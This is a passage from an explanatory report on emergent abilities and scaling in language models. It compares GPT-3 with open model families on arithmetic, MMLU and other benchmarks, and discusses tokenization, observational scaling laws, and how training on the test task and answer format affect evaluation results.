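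GPT-3's failures may not carry over to open models either. TruthfulQA tests common falsehoods, with questions that targeted GPT-3. Touvron and colleagues report that GPT-3 answered truthfully 31% of the time at 1.3B parameters, 22% at 6B and 28% at 175B. The scores of the four LLaMA models rise steadily with size, from 33% to 57%. The GPT-3 results alone might suggest that scale doesn't help with this task. All these scores were assigned by models trained to grade written answers, so they aren't comparable with multiple-choice results on the same test.

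### Arithmetic

The LLaMA, LLaMA-2, Mistral 7B and Mixtral papers test mathematics with word problems such as GSM8K, which require more than calculation. For plain sums, the best published comparison is with two older open models from EleutherAI, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and GPT-NeoX (20 billion). Their scores appear in *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), which leaves the GPT-3 columns blank because running those tests would have cost too much. The GPT-3 figures below therefore come from Brown and colleagues.

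| Task (% correct) | GPT-J 6B | GPT-3 13B | GPT-NeoX 20B | GPT-3 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-digit addition | 88.0 | 56 | 99.2 | 100 |
| 3-digit addition | 35.7 | 8.4 | 59.9 | 80.4 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 49.7 | under 10 | 81.9 | 94.2 |
| 4-digit addition | 5.8 | under 10 | 15.2 | 25.5 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 28.2 | under 10 | 45.2 | 29.2 |

The parameter threshold fails again. GPT-3 6.7B got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the slightly smaller GPT-J got more than a third.

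GPT-3's compute threshold for three-digit arithmetic is between 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs (the 6.7B model) and 2.3 × 10²² (the 13B model). EleutherAI's 6B model, GPT-J, is only just consistent with this threshold, since Wei and colleagues list its compute as 1.4 × 10²². The scores differ much more than the thresholds do. GPT-J answered four times as many three-digit additions correctly as GPT-3 13B, with about 40% less compute.

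The prompts contained five solved examples for the EleutherAI models and fifty for GPT-3. This could account for some of the gap, since GPT-3 13B did better on two-digit addition with one example than with fifty. Training data is a more likely cause, because EleutherAI trained GPT-J and GPT-NeoX on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes machine-generated exercises of this kind in a set called DM Mathematics.

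Size matters among open models too. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) confirms that GPT-NeoX does simple arithmetic well and that GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model whose weights OpenAI released, can't. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) tested a range of models and found that parameter count, training data, prompts and tokenization all mattered. When two model families differ in all four, their scores can't show which factor caused the difference.

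### How models split numbers

GPT-3's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, uses byte pair encoding. It starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary reaches a set size. As a result, only common strings of digits get their own tokens. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, describe the result as haphazard. For example, 710 may have its own token while 711 does not. Meta's tokenizer for LLaMA and LLaMA-2 and Mistral's tokenizer always split numbers into single digits.

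Take the sum 710 + 711 = 1421. The GPT-3 splits shown here for 711 and 1421 are only illustrative.

| | 710 | 711 | 1421 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 710 | 71, 1 | 14, 21 |
| LLaMA | 7, 1, 0 | 7, 1, 1 | 1, 4, 2, 1 |

When adding 710 and 711, LLaMA receives each digit as a separate symbol, in matching positions. It can add 0 and 1, then 1 and 1, then 7 and 7, and the same ten symbols are enough for any sum. GPT-3 receives 710 as one symbol and 711 as two. To add the final digits, it must have learned that the symbol for 710 ends in 0, and similar facts about hundreds of other symbols. The numbers in the next sum may be split differently.

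Splitting numbers into single digits also has a drawback, because the model must get more tokens right. To answer 1421, LLaMA needs four correct tokens, while GPT-3 needs only two in this example. If each token were correct 95% of the time, independently, LLaMA would get the whole answer right 81% of the time and GPT-3 90%.

Singh and Strouse measured how much the grouping of digits can change a single model's accuracy at addition. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits long numbers into groups of three from the left, so that 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Adding commas, as in 8,302,080, makes the groups start from the right. The models added numbers of seven to nine digits, with eight solved examples in the prompt. Commas raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8%, and GPT-4's from 84.4% to 98.9%.

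Singh and Strouse tested whether the improvement came from the familiarity of commas or from the extra tokens, which give the model more computation. Other separators, such as a hash sign, worked about as well as commas. Extra tokens that left the grouping unchanged didn't help.

The errors are also consistent with misaligned digit groups. When the answer had more digits than either number being added, its three-digit groups no longer lined up with those of the two numbers. GPT-3.5 got only about 8% of these sums right without separators. In almost all the wrong answers, the first three digits were correct and the fourth was wrong.

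This experiment shows that changing only how digits are grouped can move an arithmetic score by more than 20 points. It doesn't show how GPT-3 would have performed if OpenAI had trained it on single digits, because Singh and Strouse changed only the input to already trained models. Single-digit splitting also doesn't explain every difference between model families. Singh and Strouse list GPT-J's tokenizer as ordinary byte pair encoding, like GPT-3's, yet GPT-J was much better at addition than GPT-3 13B.

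Whether a model is open or closed also doesn't determine its tokenizer. Google's closed PaLM splits numbers into single digits, and the open OLMo uses ordinary byte pair encoding. If LLaMA-2 turned out to learn addition at a smaller scale than GPT-3, its tokenizer would be one of the first explanations to check.

### How far to trust scores from different papers

Differences in testing can move MMLU scores by a few points. When Mistral AI tested LLaMA-2 with its own code, the 7B model scored 44.4%, compared with 45.3% in Meta's paper, and the 70B model scored 69.9%, compared with 68.9%. Mistral 7B's reported score rose from 60.1% in its own paper to 62.5% in the Mixtral paper three months later. Prompts make a larger difference, as GPT-3 175B scored 43.9% with solved examples and about 37.7% without them.

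These differences are too small to undermine the finding that 7B models can score well above chance, but they make LLaMA-2 7B's narrow lead over GPT-3 175B unreliable. That lead is 1.4 points with Meta's score and 0.5 with Mistral AI's.

On other benchmarks, the scoring rules can matter far more. The Mixtral paper gives LLaMA-2 70B two scores on GSM8K, 69.6% and 53.6%. The higher score comes from taking the most common of the model's eight answers to each problem.

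Published tables also can't show how abruptly these families gained the ability. The smallest LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models already scored above chance on MMLU, so any jump happened at a smaller size that Meta didn't release. Among the released LLaMA models, scores rise by 12, 11 and 6 points from one size to the next, with no sudden leap.

Leaked test questions could also inflate scores. For GPT-3's arithmetic, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems in their test and found only 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. The model also made mistakes such as forgetting to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating rather than recalling answers.

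MMLU is more exposed to leakage into training data, because students collected its questions from freely available websites and the test has been public since 2020. Any of these models may have been trained on some of the questions, and outsiders can't check Mistral 7B because Mistral AI hasn't published its training data. But leakage would have to be extensive to explain the results on its own. A model that guessed whenever it hadn't memorised the answer would need to memorise about 13% of the test to match LLaMA 7B, and 47% to match Mistral 7B.

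Training on the test task, for example on other multiple-choice questions, is harder to rule out because a search for copied questions wouldn't detect it.

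## Statistical fits across many open families

LLaMA-2 comes in three sizes and Mistral 7B in one, too few to show the shape of a curve. Pooling many open families gives more points, but it requires a common scale for models with very different training recipes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built such a scale from 77 open base models in 21 families, including LLaMA, LLaMA-2, Mistral, Qwen and Pythia. They found that several abilities Wei and colleagues had listed as emergent rise along smooth curves that all the families share. The families differ in how much compute they need to move along these curves.

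### From benchmark scores to capability

Fitting an ordinary scaling law requires one model family trained at many sizes. Ruan and colleagues trained no models and instead collected existing models' scores on eight standard benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K, the programming test HumanEval and several commonsense tests. Most of the scores came from public leaderboards that test all models the same way.

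Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the others, so the eight scores for each model overlap a lot. Principal component analysis removes this overlap by replacing the scores with a few weighted sums, called components, chosen to keep as much of the variation between models as possible. The first component is roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounts for nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasises mathematics and coding, and the third mainly programming. Together the three account for about 97%, so they describe a model almost as well as the original scores do.

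Call these three numbers S. The method then rests on two equations:

S ≈ θ_f log(C) + ν_f

accuracy on a harder task ≈ σ(β · S + α)

C is training compute, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The first equation converts compute into capability, and the subscript f means each family has its own θ and ν. The second converts capability into accuracy on a new task, such as unscrambling words. Its β and α depend on the task but not on the family. If both equations hold, LLaMA-2 and Pythia need different amounts of compute to reach a given S, but models from the two families with the same S should do equally well on the task.

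The first equation fits well within model families. In each family with a consistent training recipe, log-compute explains over 90% of the variation in the first component. The fit is looser for the other two components.

### LLaMA-2-equivalent compute

Capability has no natural unit, so Ruan and colleagues express it as the compute that LLaMA-2 would have needed to do equally well on the task. Write P for β · S + α, the quantity inside the sigmoid. Within one family, P is a straight line in log-compute:

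P = w_f log₁₀(C) + b_f

To find a model's LLaMA-2-equivalent compute, compute P from its benchmark scores, then read LLaMA-2's line backwards:

log₁₀(equivalent compute) = (P − b) / w, with LLaMA-2's values of b and w.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that LLaMA-2's line on some task is P = 2 log₁₀(C) − 46. Family A is more efficient than LLaMA-2, with P = 2 log₁₀(C) − 45.4, and Family B is less efficient, with P = 2 log₁₀(C) − 47. Each family has a model trained with 10²³ FLOPs.

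| Invented example | Family A | Family B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual training compute | 10²³ | 10²³ |
| P | 46 − 45.4 = 0.6 | 46 − 47 = −1 |
| LLaMA-2-equivalent compute | 10^23.3 = 2.0 × 10²³ | 10^22.5 = 3.2 × 10²² |
| Predicted accuracy, σ(P) | 65% | 27% |
| Compute the family needs for 50% | 5.0 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10²³ |

The two models used the same amount of compute but have very different scores, so the families seem to follow different curves when scores are plotted against actual compute. When scores are plotted against LLaMA-2-equivalent compute, both models lie on one curve. Family B still needs about six times as much actual compute as Family A to reach 50%.

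Real families differ by more than this. The table below gives published benchmark data for seven models. The last column comes from putting their scores into the formula that Ruan and colleagues fitted for two-digit multiplication.

| Model | Actual training compute | MMLU score (%) | LLaMA-2-equivalent compute for multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 (1.3B) | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 43.9 | 5.4 × 10²² |
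| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 39.4 | 1.1 × 10²² |
| Pythia 12B | 2.2 × 10²² | 25.6 | 2.4 × 10²² |
| OPT-66B | 7.1 × 10²² | 27.0 | 1.1 × 10²² |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 8.4 × 10²² | 43.8 | 7.6 × 10²² |
| BLOOM 176B | 3.9 × 10²³ | 30.9 | 4.9 × 10²² |
| Mistral 7B | unknown | 64.2 | 4.0 × 10²³ |

The formula recovers LLaMA-2 7B's true training compute to within about 10%. Mistral 7B's training compute is unknown, but the formula estimates that it performs this task as well as a LLaMA-2 model trained with about 4 × 10²³ FLOPs, which is what a 34-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model would have used. This figure measures performance and doesn't estimate the compute used to train Mistral 7B.

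In the MMLU column, every LLaMA model is consistent with GPT-3's compute threshold, but Qwen1.5-0.5B is not. It scores 14 points above chance with about a third of the compute used to train GPT-3 13B, which scored near chance. Neither GPT-3's compute threshold nor its parameter threshold therefore holds across all open families, though training aimed at this type of question may partly explain Qwen's score. Phi-1.5 looks like an even more extreme exception, but its compute total omits what other models used to generate its synthetic training text.

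By contrast, the multilingual model BLOOM scores 31%, only just above chance, while GPT-3 175B scored 44%. BLOOM has slightly more parameters than GPT-3 and used about a quarter more training compute.

### The test on four "emergent" tasks

A curve with enough parameters can fit almost any data, so the important test is whether it predicts the performance of models left out of the fit. Ruan and colleagues chose four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than LLaMA-2 7B and held out the 30 stronger ones.

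With that cutoff, arithmetic was too easy to predict because many of the 47 models already did it almost perfectly. The researchers therefore lowered the cutoff for the two arithmetic tasks to a quarter of that value, about 2.1 × 10²² FLOPs. They also dropped GSM8K from the benchmarks used for the prediction, since its word problems already require arithmetic.

For comparison, they fitted the same kind of curve to raw training compute. The table shows the root mean squared error on held-out models, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

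| Task | Error using raw compute | Error using capability |
|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 6 |
| Persian questions | 14 | 6 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

Raw compute gave its worst predictions on arithmetic, where an error of 35 points made them nearly useless. An error that large is what one would expect if families with equal compute differ as much as the models above. Parameter count did worse than compute. In seven of eight comparisons that varied the cutoff, the capability measure still gave much lower errors overall.

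The predictions are still far from exact. An error of 10 points on multiplication is large for anyone who wants to know whether a model is reliable. For Persian questions, few of the weaker models scored above chance, so the uncertainty around the curve is wide. On another task from Wei and colleagues' list, transliteration into the phonetic alphabet, the curve predicted the rise but not its exact shape. Ruan and colleagues suggest that their benchmarks don't cover the skills required for this task.

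They also published their formulas in May 2024, before newer models came out, and promised to test the formulas on those models four months later. By September they had collected results for 20 new models from eight families, including Qwen2-72B and Llama 3.1 405B, which is far larger than any model in the original data. The curves for the four tasks extrapolated well to these models. This is better evidence than the held-out test, because nobody could have adjusted the method to suit models that did not yet exist.

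### From a jump to a steep slope

Wei and colleagues often had about five models per curve, spaced too far apart in scale to tell a jump from a steep slope. With dozens of models from different families, some fall on the slope itself, so the shape of the curve can be seen.

The published formulas show how steep each curve is:

| Task | LLaMA-2-equivalent compute at 50% accuracy | Increase in compute that takes accuracy from 10% to 90% |
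|---|---|---|
| 3-digit subtraction | 4.2 × 10²² | 6-fold |
| 2-digit multiplication | 1.0 × 10²³ | 95-fold |
| Word unscrambling | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 160-fold |
| Persian questions | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 80-fold |

Subtraction goes from mostly wrong to mostly right within a sixfold increase in compute, so the whole rise would fit inside the fourteenfold gap between GPT-3 13B and 175B. Unscrambling improves much more gradually, over a 160-fold increase. The LLaMA-2 family covers only a tenfold range, so no two of its models could show a jump from failure to success on unscrambling. How abrupt an ability looks therefore depends on the task and on the spacing of the models, and both can differ between a closed and an open family for reasons unrelated to openness.

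In order of their midpoints, the LLaMA-2 tasks are subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling and Persian. GPT-3's results are consistent with the order of the first two, since its largest model did far better at three-digit subtraction than at two-digit multiplication.

Model families need not all follow the same order, however. They would have to if capability were a single number, but it has three components, and a family trained mostly on code can be far ahead on one and behind on another. Tasks also weight the components differently. The HumanEval programming score, for example, has heavy weight in the formula for subtraction but almost none in the one for unscrambling. The multiplication formula gives Pythia 12B about twice the LLaMA-2-equivalent compute of Qwen1.5-0.5B, but on MMLU Pythia is still at chance and Qwen is well above it.

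Whether these abilities still count as emergent, meaning unpredictable from smaller models, depends on how strictly one reads Wei and colleagues' definition. Ruan and colleagues often predicted where performance would rise steeply using only models that were barely above chance on the task, which counts against calling the abilities emergent. But their prediction for a large model also uses that model's own scores on other benchmarks, which is more information than Wei and colleagues had in mind.

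### GPT-4 and chain-of-thought prompting

All 77 base models are open, so these fits can't show whether GPT-3 lies on the same curves. The only closed models in the study are among its 27 chat models, six of which are versions of GPT or Claude. Ruan and colleagues looked at the chat models on two agent tests, AgentBench and AgentBoard, in which a model has to complete a task by taking actions over many rounds.

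The capability measure needs only benchmark scores, so it works for models whose training compute is secret. Ruan and colleagues held out the top tenth of models on each test (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, only GPT-4 on AgentBoard) and fitted the curve to the rest. The typical error on the held-out models was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard. HumanEval had the largest weight in both formulas.

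This is a rare case where one curve covers both closed and open models. It suggests that GPT-4's performance as an agent was about what one would expect from its standard benchmark scores, given the pattern among open chat models. But this test held out only one or two models. When Ruan and colleagues instead held out a fifth of the AgentBench models, the curve somewhat underestimated the strongest ones. Also, most of the closed models' benchmark scores came from their developers' reports rather than a common test procedure.

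Ruan and colleagues tested whether chain-of-thought prompting helps only large models. They fitted one curve to GSM8K scores from plain few-shot prompts and another to scores from prompts with eight worked examples that included the reasoning. They again fitted the curves only to models trained with no more compute than LLaMA-2 7B, then predicted the scores of stronger models.

| LLaMA-2-equivalent compute | Plain prompt | Chain of thought |
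|---|---|---|
| 6 × 10²¹ | 2% | 2% |
| 8.4 × 10²² (LLaMA-2 7B) | 6% | 17% |
| 8.4 × 10²³ (LLaMA-2 70B) | 17% | 61% |

In the fitted curves, chain-of-thought prompting does nothing for the weakest models and adds 44 points for the strongest. This matches the early reports, but the gain grows smoothly. Most families benefit at a similar rate. Phi and DeepSeek-Coder, which was trained on code, start to benefit earlier and then gain more slowly. This suggests that training data is a cause. For models released later, the prediction for chain of thought was reasonably accurate, while the one for plain prompts was somewhat off.

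### Predicting one test from other tests

The main weakness of this evidence is that it predicts scores on one benchmark from scores on others. Ruan and colleagues clarified in July 2024 that their predictions start from standard benchmark scores, not from training compute. In May 2024, their formula could not have predicted how well Llama 3.1 405B would unscramble words, because someone first had to train the model and run the eight benchmarks on it. Running the unscrambling test too would then have taken little extra effort.

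So the fits don't show when a new family will acquire an ability. Predicting that requires knowing how capability changes with compute within that family, which takes several trained models from it. Ruan and colleagues found that extrapolating from raw compute within one family usually required at least five models and was still unreliable. Extrapolations from Qwen1.5 and from OPT were each accurate on one task and inaccurate on another.

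A smooth curve against capability could also hide a jump against compute. If a family's MMLU score and its Persian score both jumped at the same model size, a plot of one against the other wouldn't show it. The straight lines within families are evidence against this, but most families have only a handful of models, and three or four points can't rule out a jump between them. The method also doesn't account for leaked test questions, which could raise a model's benchmark scores without improving its performance on the harder task.

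The remaining evidence is still useful for the question of transfer. On the tasks tested, such as subtraction and unscrambling, LLaMA-2 and Qwen models with the same general scores mostly don't differ widely, so these abilities don't seem to depend much on peculiarities of each developer's training recipe.

### Forecasting a family from one small model

Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), in *Sloth*, tried to make the forecast that Ruan and colleagues could not, predicting a large model before anyone trains it. They extended the data to 30 families and 12 benchmarks, and they also assume that a few underlying skills drive all the scores. For each skill,

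skill = a_f + b₁ log(N) + b₂ log(D) + b₃ log(N) log(D)

with N for parameters and D for training tokens. Only the starting level, a_f, belongs to the family. The other coefficients are the same for everyone, so one small model is enough to place a new family.

The invented Family B shows why this helps. Suppose other families have already established that P rises by 2 for each tenfold increase in compute. One small Family B model, trained with 10²² FLOPs, has P = −3 and gets 5% on the task. The family's line is then P = 2 log₁₀(C) − 47, which predicts 50% success at 3.2 × 10²³ FLOPs. In practice, researchers estimate the small model's skill from all its benchmark scores, so the forecast doesn't depend on measuring a 5% success rate accurately.

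Maia Polo and colleagues gave their method only the smallest model of each test family and used it to predict the performance of the larger ones. The method often beat the alternatives, including a version of Ruan and colleagues' approach adapted to the same problem. It also predicted the coding score of Llama 3 70B, which they had left out of the fit, with what they call decent accuracy.

If the shared coefficients are right, a less efficient model family needs more compute than another family by the same factor for every ability that draws on the same skill. It would gain those abilities in the same order, but at higher compute. The order could differ between families only for abilities that rely on different skills.

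*Sloth* also gives a reason not to measure scale by training compute alone. The skill it labels "reasoning", which covers GSM8K, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, depends mostly on model size and only slightly on the number of training tokens. Knowledge, which covers common-sense tests such as HellaSwag, depends strongly on both. A small model trained for a long time, like Meta's small models, may therefore reason worse than a larger model trained with the same compute.

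The method still needs at least one model from the family. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) needs no such model to predict when an ability will arrive. It uses release date to predict the first component, then uses that component to predict the benchmark score. This approach performed best of the six it compared. The forecasts apply to the best models of a given date, not to any particular family.

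In a much larger study, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how well the best models perform for a given amount of pretraining compute. They used about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, most of them fine-tuned after pretraining. For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid from compute to the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to models from one period remained accurate for the next. On hard mathematics problems, the curve kept moving up. They estimate that the top score a 13B model could reach on those problems rose from 3% to 94% over the period, compared with a rise from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

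A parameter or compute threshold for mathematics therefore goes out of date quickly, while one for broad knowledge lasts longer. Zhang and colleagues also found that base models trained with more compute often score lower than ones trained with less. Compute is a fairly reliable guide to the best performance developers can get out of a model, but a poor guide to how any single base model will score.

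### How often scaling is regular

Ruan and colleagues tested a handful of tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) looked at 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell with scale, rose and then fell, fluctuated, showed no trend, or stayed flat before a sudden rise. The models came from an earlier study that had trained them on several public datasets.

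Lourie and colleagues predict task scores from pretraining loss, whereas Ruan and colleagues predict them from other benchmark scores. Lourie and colleagues count a task as predictable only if its score is close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They classify a sigmoid as a "breakthrough", one of the irregular types, because it is hard to extrapolate from the flat part. The curves for subtraction and unscrambling would probably be irregular by this standard. The two groups disagree more about whether the rise can be predicted than about the shape of these curves, and Ruan and colleagues have an advantage in predicting it because they know each model's other scores.

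But the sigmoid only rises with general capability, so it can't fit tasks on which larger models do worse or scores go up and down. Ruan and colleagues took their tasks from a list of abilities that large models had already gained, so such tasks were unlikely to be included. Their success is therefore evidence about abilities that do emerge, not about benchmarks in general.

Lourie and colleagues also show how much scaling results depend on the experimental set-up. They compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three scaled differently in the two studies. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, scores rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in the other. The groups had used different prompts and different numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study showed no trend because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

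Their most important result for comparing families is that the text used to measure pretraining loss can reverse a comparison, even when every model is measured on the same text. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on the RedPajama dataset reached good scores at a higher loss than models trained on another dataset, C4, when the researchers measured loss on C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. Two families could therefore gain an ability at the same loss on one text but at different losses on another.

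Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice and allow that better methods may make scaling more regular. One attempt, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), replaces the fixed curve with a neural network trained on the checkpoint histories of open models. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for a standard sigmoid fit, and it also worked on model families absent from its training data. Unlike the formulas of Ruan and colleagues, it needs the model's accuracy at earlier checkpoints, which only developers who save and release those checkpoints can supply.

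## Experiments that give every family the same task training

The statistical fits show that open families need different amounts of compute to reach the same score, but they don't explain why. One possible reason is that some developers add exam-style questions to the pretraining data, which probably raises a model's exam scores even if it has no more knowledge than other models. Researchers have tested this by training every model on the same task data before evaluating it. This removes most of the differences between open families on MMLU and GSM8K, and the abilities appear in much smaller models.

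### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found examples of training on the test task in developers' own reports. Stability AI reworked some of StableLM 2's pretraining data to resemble question answering. Google and Meta chose the data mixtures for Gemma and Llama 3 by checking which ones did well on benchmarks.

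*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, which scores a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, then trains a classifier to find similar documents in the whole collection.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues consider training on the test task acceptable, or at least unavoidable. They also doubt that outsiders can reliably detect it, because most developers keep their pretraining data private. So they gave every model the same large amount of task training, enough to make earlier differences in that training unimportant.

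### Equal practice for 56 models

The researchers tested 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began reporting practices that could count as training on the test task. The researchers needed each model's token count to calculate its training compute, so they could not include Mistral 7B, whose token count is not public.

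To prepare each model for MMLU, the researchers trained it on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, they used about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model went through the data three times, which took very little compute compared with pretraining. The researchers also repeated the experiment on 36 chat and instruction-tuned models.

| Models and test | Gap between newer and older models at equal compute (points) | Gap after equal fine-tuning (points) |
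|---|---|---|
| Base, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Base, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Chat, MMLU | 6.3 | 0.1 |
| Chat, GSM8K | 15.4 | 2.7 |

The newer models did much better than the older ones before fine-tuning, but the two groups of base models did equally well afterwards. The older models improved far more, and some went from chance to well above it.

The gaps come from fitting this equation to the scores:

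A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy and C its pretraining compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.25 on MMLU.
- c_e is the point of emergence, the value of log C at which accuracy starts to rise. Below it, the first term is zero and the model is at chance.
- α is the slope, or how much accuracy rises for each unit of log C above that point.
- N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute.
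- ε is random noise.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that accuracy starts to rise from 0.25 at 10²² FLOPs and gains 0.20 for each tenfold increase in compute, and that θ is 0.07. An older model trained with 10²³ FLOPs would score 0.45, and a newer one with the same compute would score 0.52. The equation adds the same θ at every scale, so it puts newer models a fixed number of points ahead, although they may actually have started to improve earlier. The equation still explains over 90% of the variation in scores.

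The researchers also created the gap artificially by giving copies of the older models some task training. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models' lead. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the difference fell to 0.6 points on each test.

The fine-tuning may have suited the older models better. At the usual learning rate, it reduced the scores of Qwen 2 and four other newer models, so the researchers used a lower rate for them. To test for this bias on MMLU, they gave every newer model the best of five learning rates and left the older models' settings unchanged. The newer models still led by only half a point.

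The adjustment was less successful on other tests. Newer models still led by 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, down from 3.6, and by 1.3 points on the hardest MATH problems, down from 1.6. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the MMLU-Pro questions to four options, the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant. This suggests that the practice has to resemble the test fairly closely for the adjustment to work, but it doesn't rule out some real improvement in the newer models.

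### Pythia, LLaMA-2 and Qwen 1.5

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared three open model families that probably had very different amounts of task training. EleutherAI trained Pythia on the Pile, which is unlikely to contain much test-like material. Meta trained LLaMA-2 mostly on web text, which may contain more. Alibaba deliberately included instruction data in Qwen 1.5's pretraining.

Before fine-tuning, Qwen 1.5 did better than both other families at any given amount of compute. Every Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU, so it wasn't clear that making Pythia larger helped. After fine-tuning, the three families followed very similar curves on MMLU and GSM8K, and none was clearly better than the others.

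Before task training, Qwen1.5-0.5B scored much higher on MMLU than Pythia 12B with a third of the compute. But if both families follow roughly the same curve after equal task training, Pythia 12B should score higher because it used more compute, and its chance-level score before that training would be a poor guide to its performance afterwards.

### Multiple-choice and cloze formats

Researchers can put the same question to a model in two ways. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the possible answers with letters, and the model has to choose a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the researchers measure the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation.

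Take a question about the main material in the Earth's core, with the options basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In multiple choice, the model has to connect "iron" with the letter B and then produce "B". In the cloze format, it only needs to find "iron" a more likely continuation than "quartz". Longer answers tend to have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so researchers often correct for length:

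score(answer) = ln P(answer | question) / number of characters in the answer

The cloze format is close to what a base model does in pretraining. Multiple choice also requires the model to handle lettered options, which small models do badly. They tend to choose A whatever the question, and a model that always chooses A scores about 25% regardless of what it learned in training.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested how format affects results on MMLU, HellaSwag and the school science questions in ARC-Challenge. Researchers usually score HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge in the cloze format.

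| Test | Gap between newer and older models, cloze (points) | Gap, multiple choice (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 6.8 |

None of the cloze gaps is statistically significant. Changing the format creates a large gap on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag and removes one on MMLU, even though the questions and models stay the same. This is also evidence that leaked questions are not the main explanation, since a model that had memorised the answers should have an advantage in either format.

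Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, proposed a testing standard that scores each model in both formats and keeps the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* uses this standard for its own models. Under it, several open models that had seemed incapable of MMLU do much better:

| Model | Multiple-choice score in the LLaMA-2 paper (%) | Better of the two formats (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 26.2 | 42.1 (cloze) |
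| MPT-7B | 26.8 | 40.6 (cloze) |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 45.3 | 46.2 (multiple choice) |

LLaMA-2 7B leads Falcon-7B by 19 points in the multiple-choice column but by at most 4 in the cloze format, since its cloze score can't be higher than 46.2%. Pythia 6.9B also gets 37.7% in the cloze format. So these models had some of the knowledge that MMLU tests, and what they mostly lacked was the ability to answer with a letter.

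Gu and colleagues found that a version of OLMo 7B acquired the two skills at different times during training. Its multiple-choice score on MMLU stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while its cloze score was already informative. By the 6ND formula, that is about 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs, close to the point of emergence that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated across many families. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) reports the same order in another training run, where the model became competent at completing sentences with facts after 70,000 steps and at answering multiple-choice questions about facts after 99,000.

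The cloze format can't properly handle options such as "none of the above", and it underestimates strong models. Llama 3 70B scores 69.0% on ARC-Challenge in the cloze format and 93.7% in multiple choice. Developers have published both kinds of score under the same benchmark name, but comparing one family's cloze score with another's multiple-choice score would be misleading.

GPT-3 may beat chance on MMLU only above a certain size partly because its smaller versions struggle to answer with letters. Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-3 in the multiple-choice format, so the smaller versions' chance-level scores don't show that they lacked the knowledge.

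### How practice moves the threshold

If task training matters this much, more of it should lower the point of emergence. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked this by testing the older models repeatedly during fine-tuning and re-estimating the point of emergence each time. They also fitted a straight line to accuracy against the logarithm of compute and calculated R², the share of the variation in accuracy that the line explains.

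| Practice examples | MMLU: point of emergence (FLOPs) | MMLU: R² of straight line | GSM8K: point of emergence (FLOPs) | GSM8K: R² of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | 0.63 | 2.2 × 10²² | 0.52 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | 0.80 | – | – |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 0.91 | 9.1 × 10²¹ | 0.67 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | 0.95 | 4.2 × 10²¹ | 0.78 |
| 320,000 | – | – | 1.3 × 10²¹ | 0.86 |

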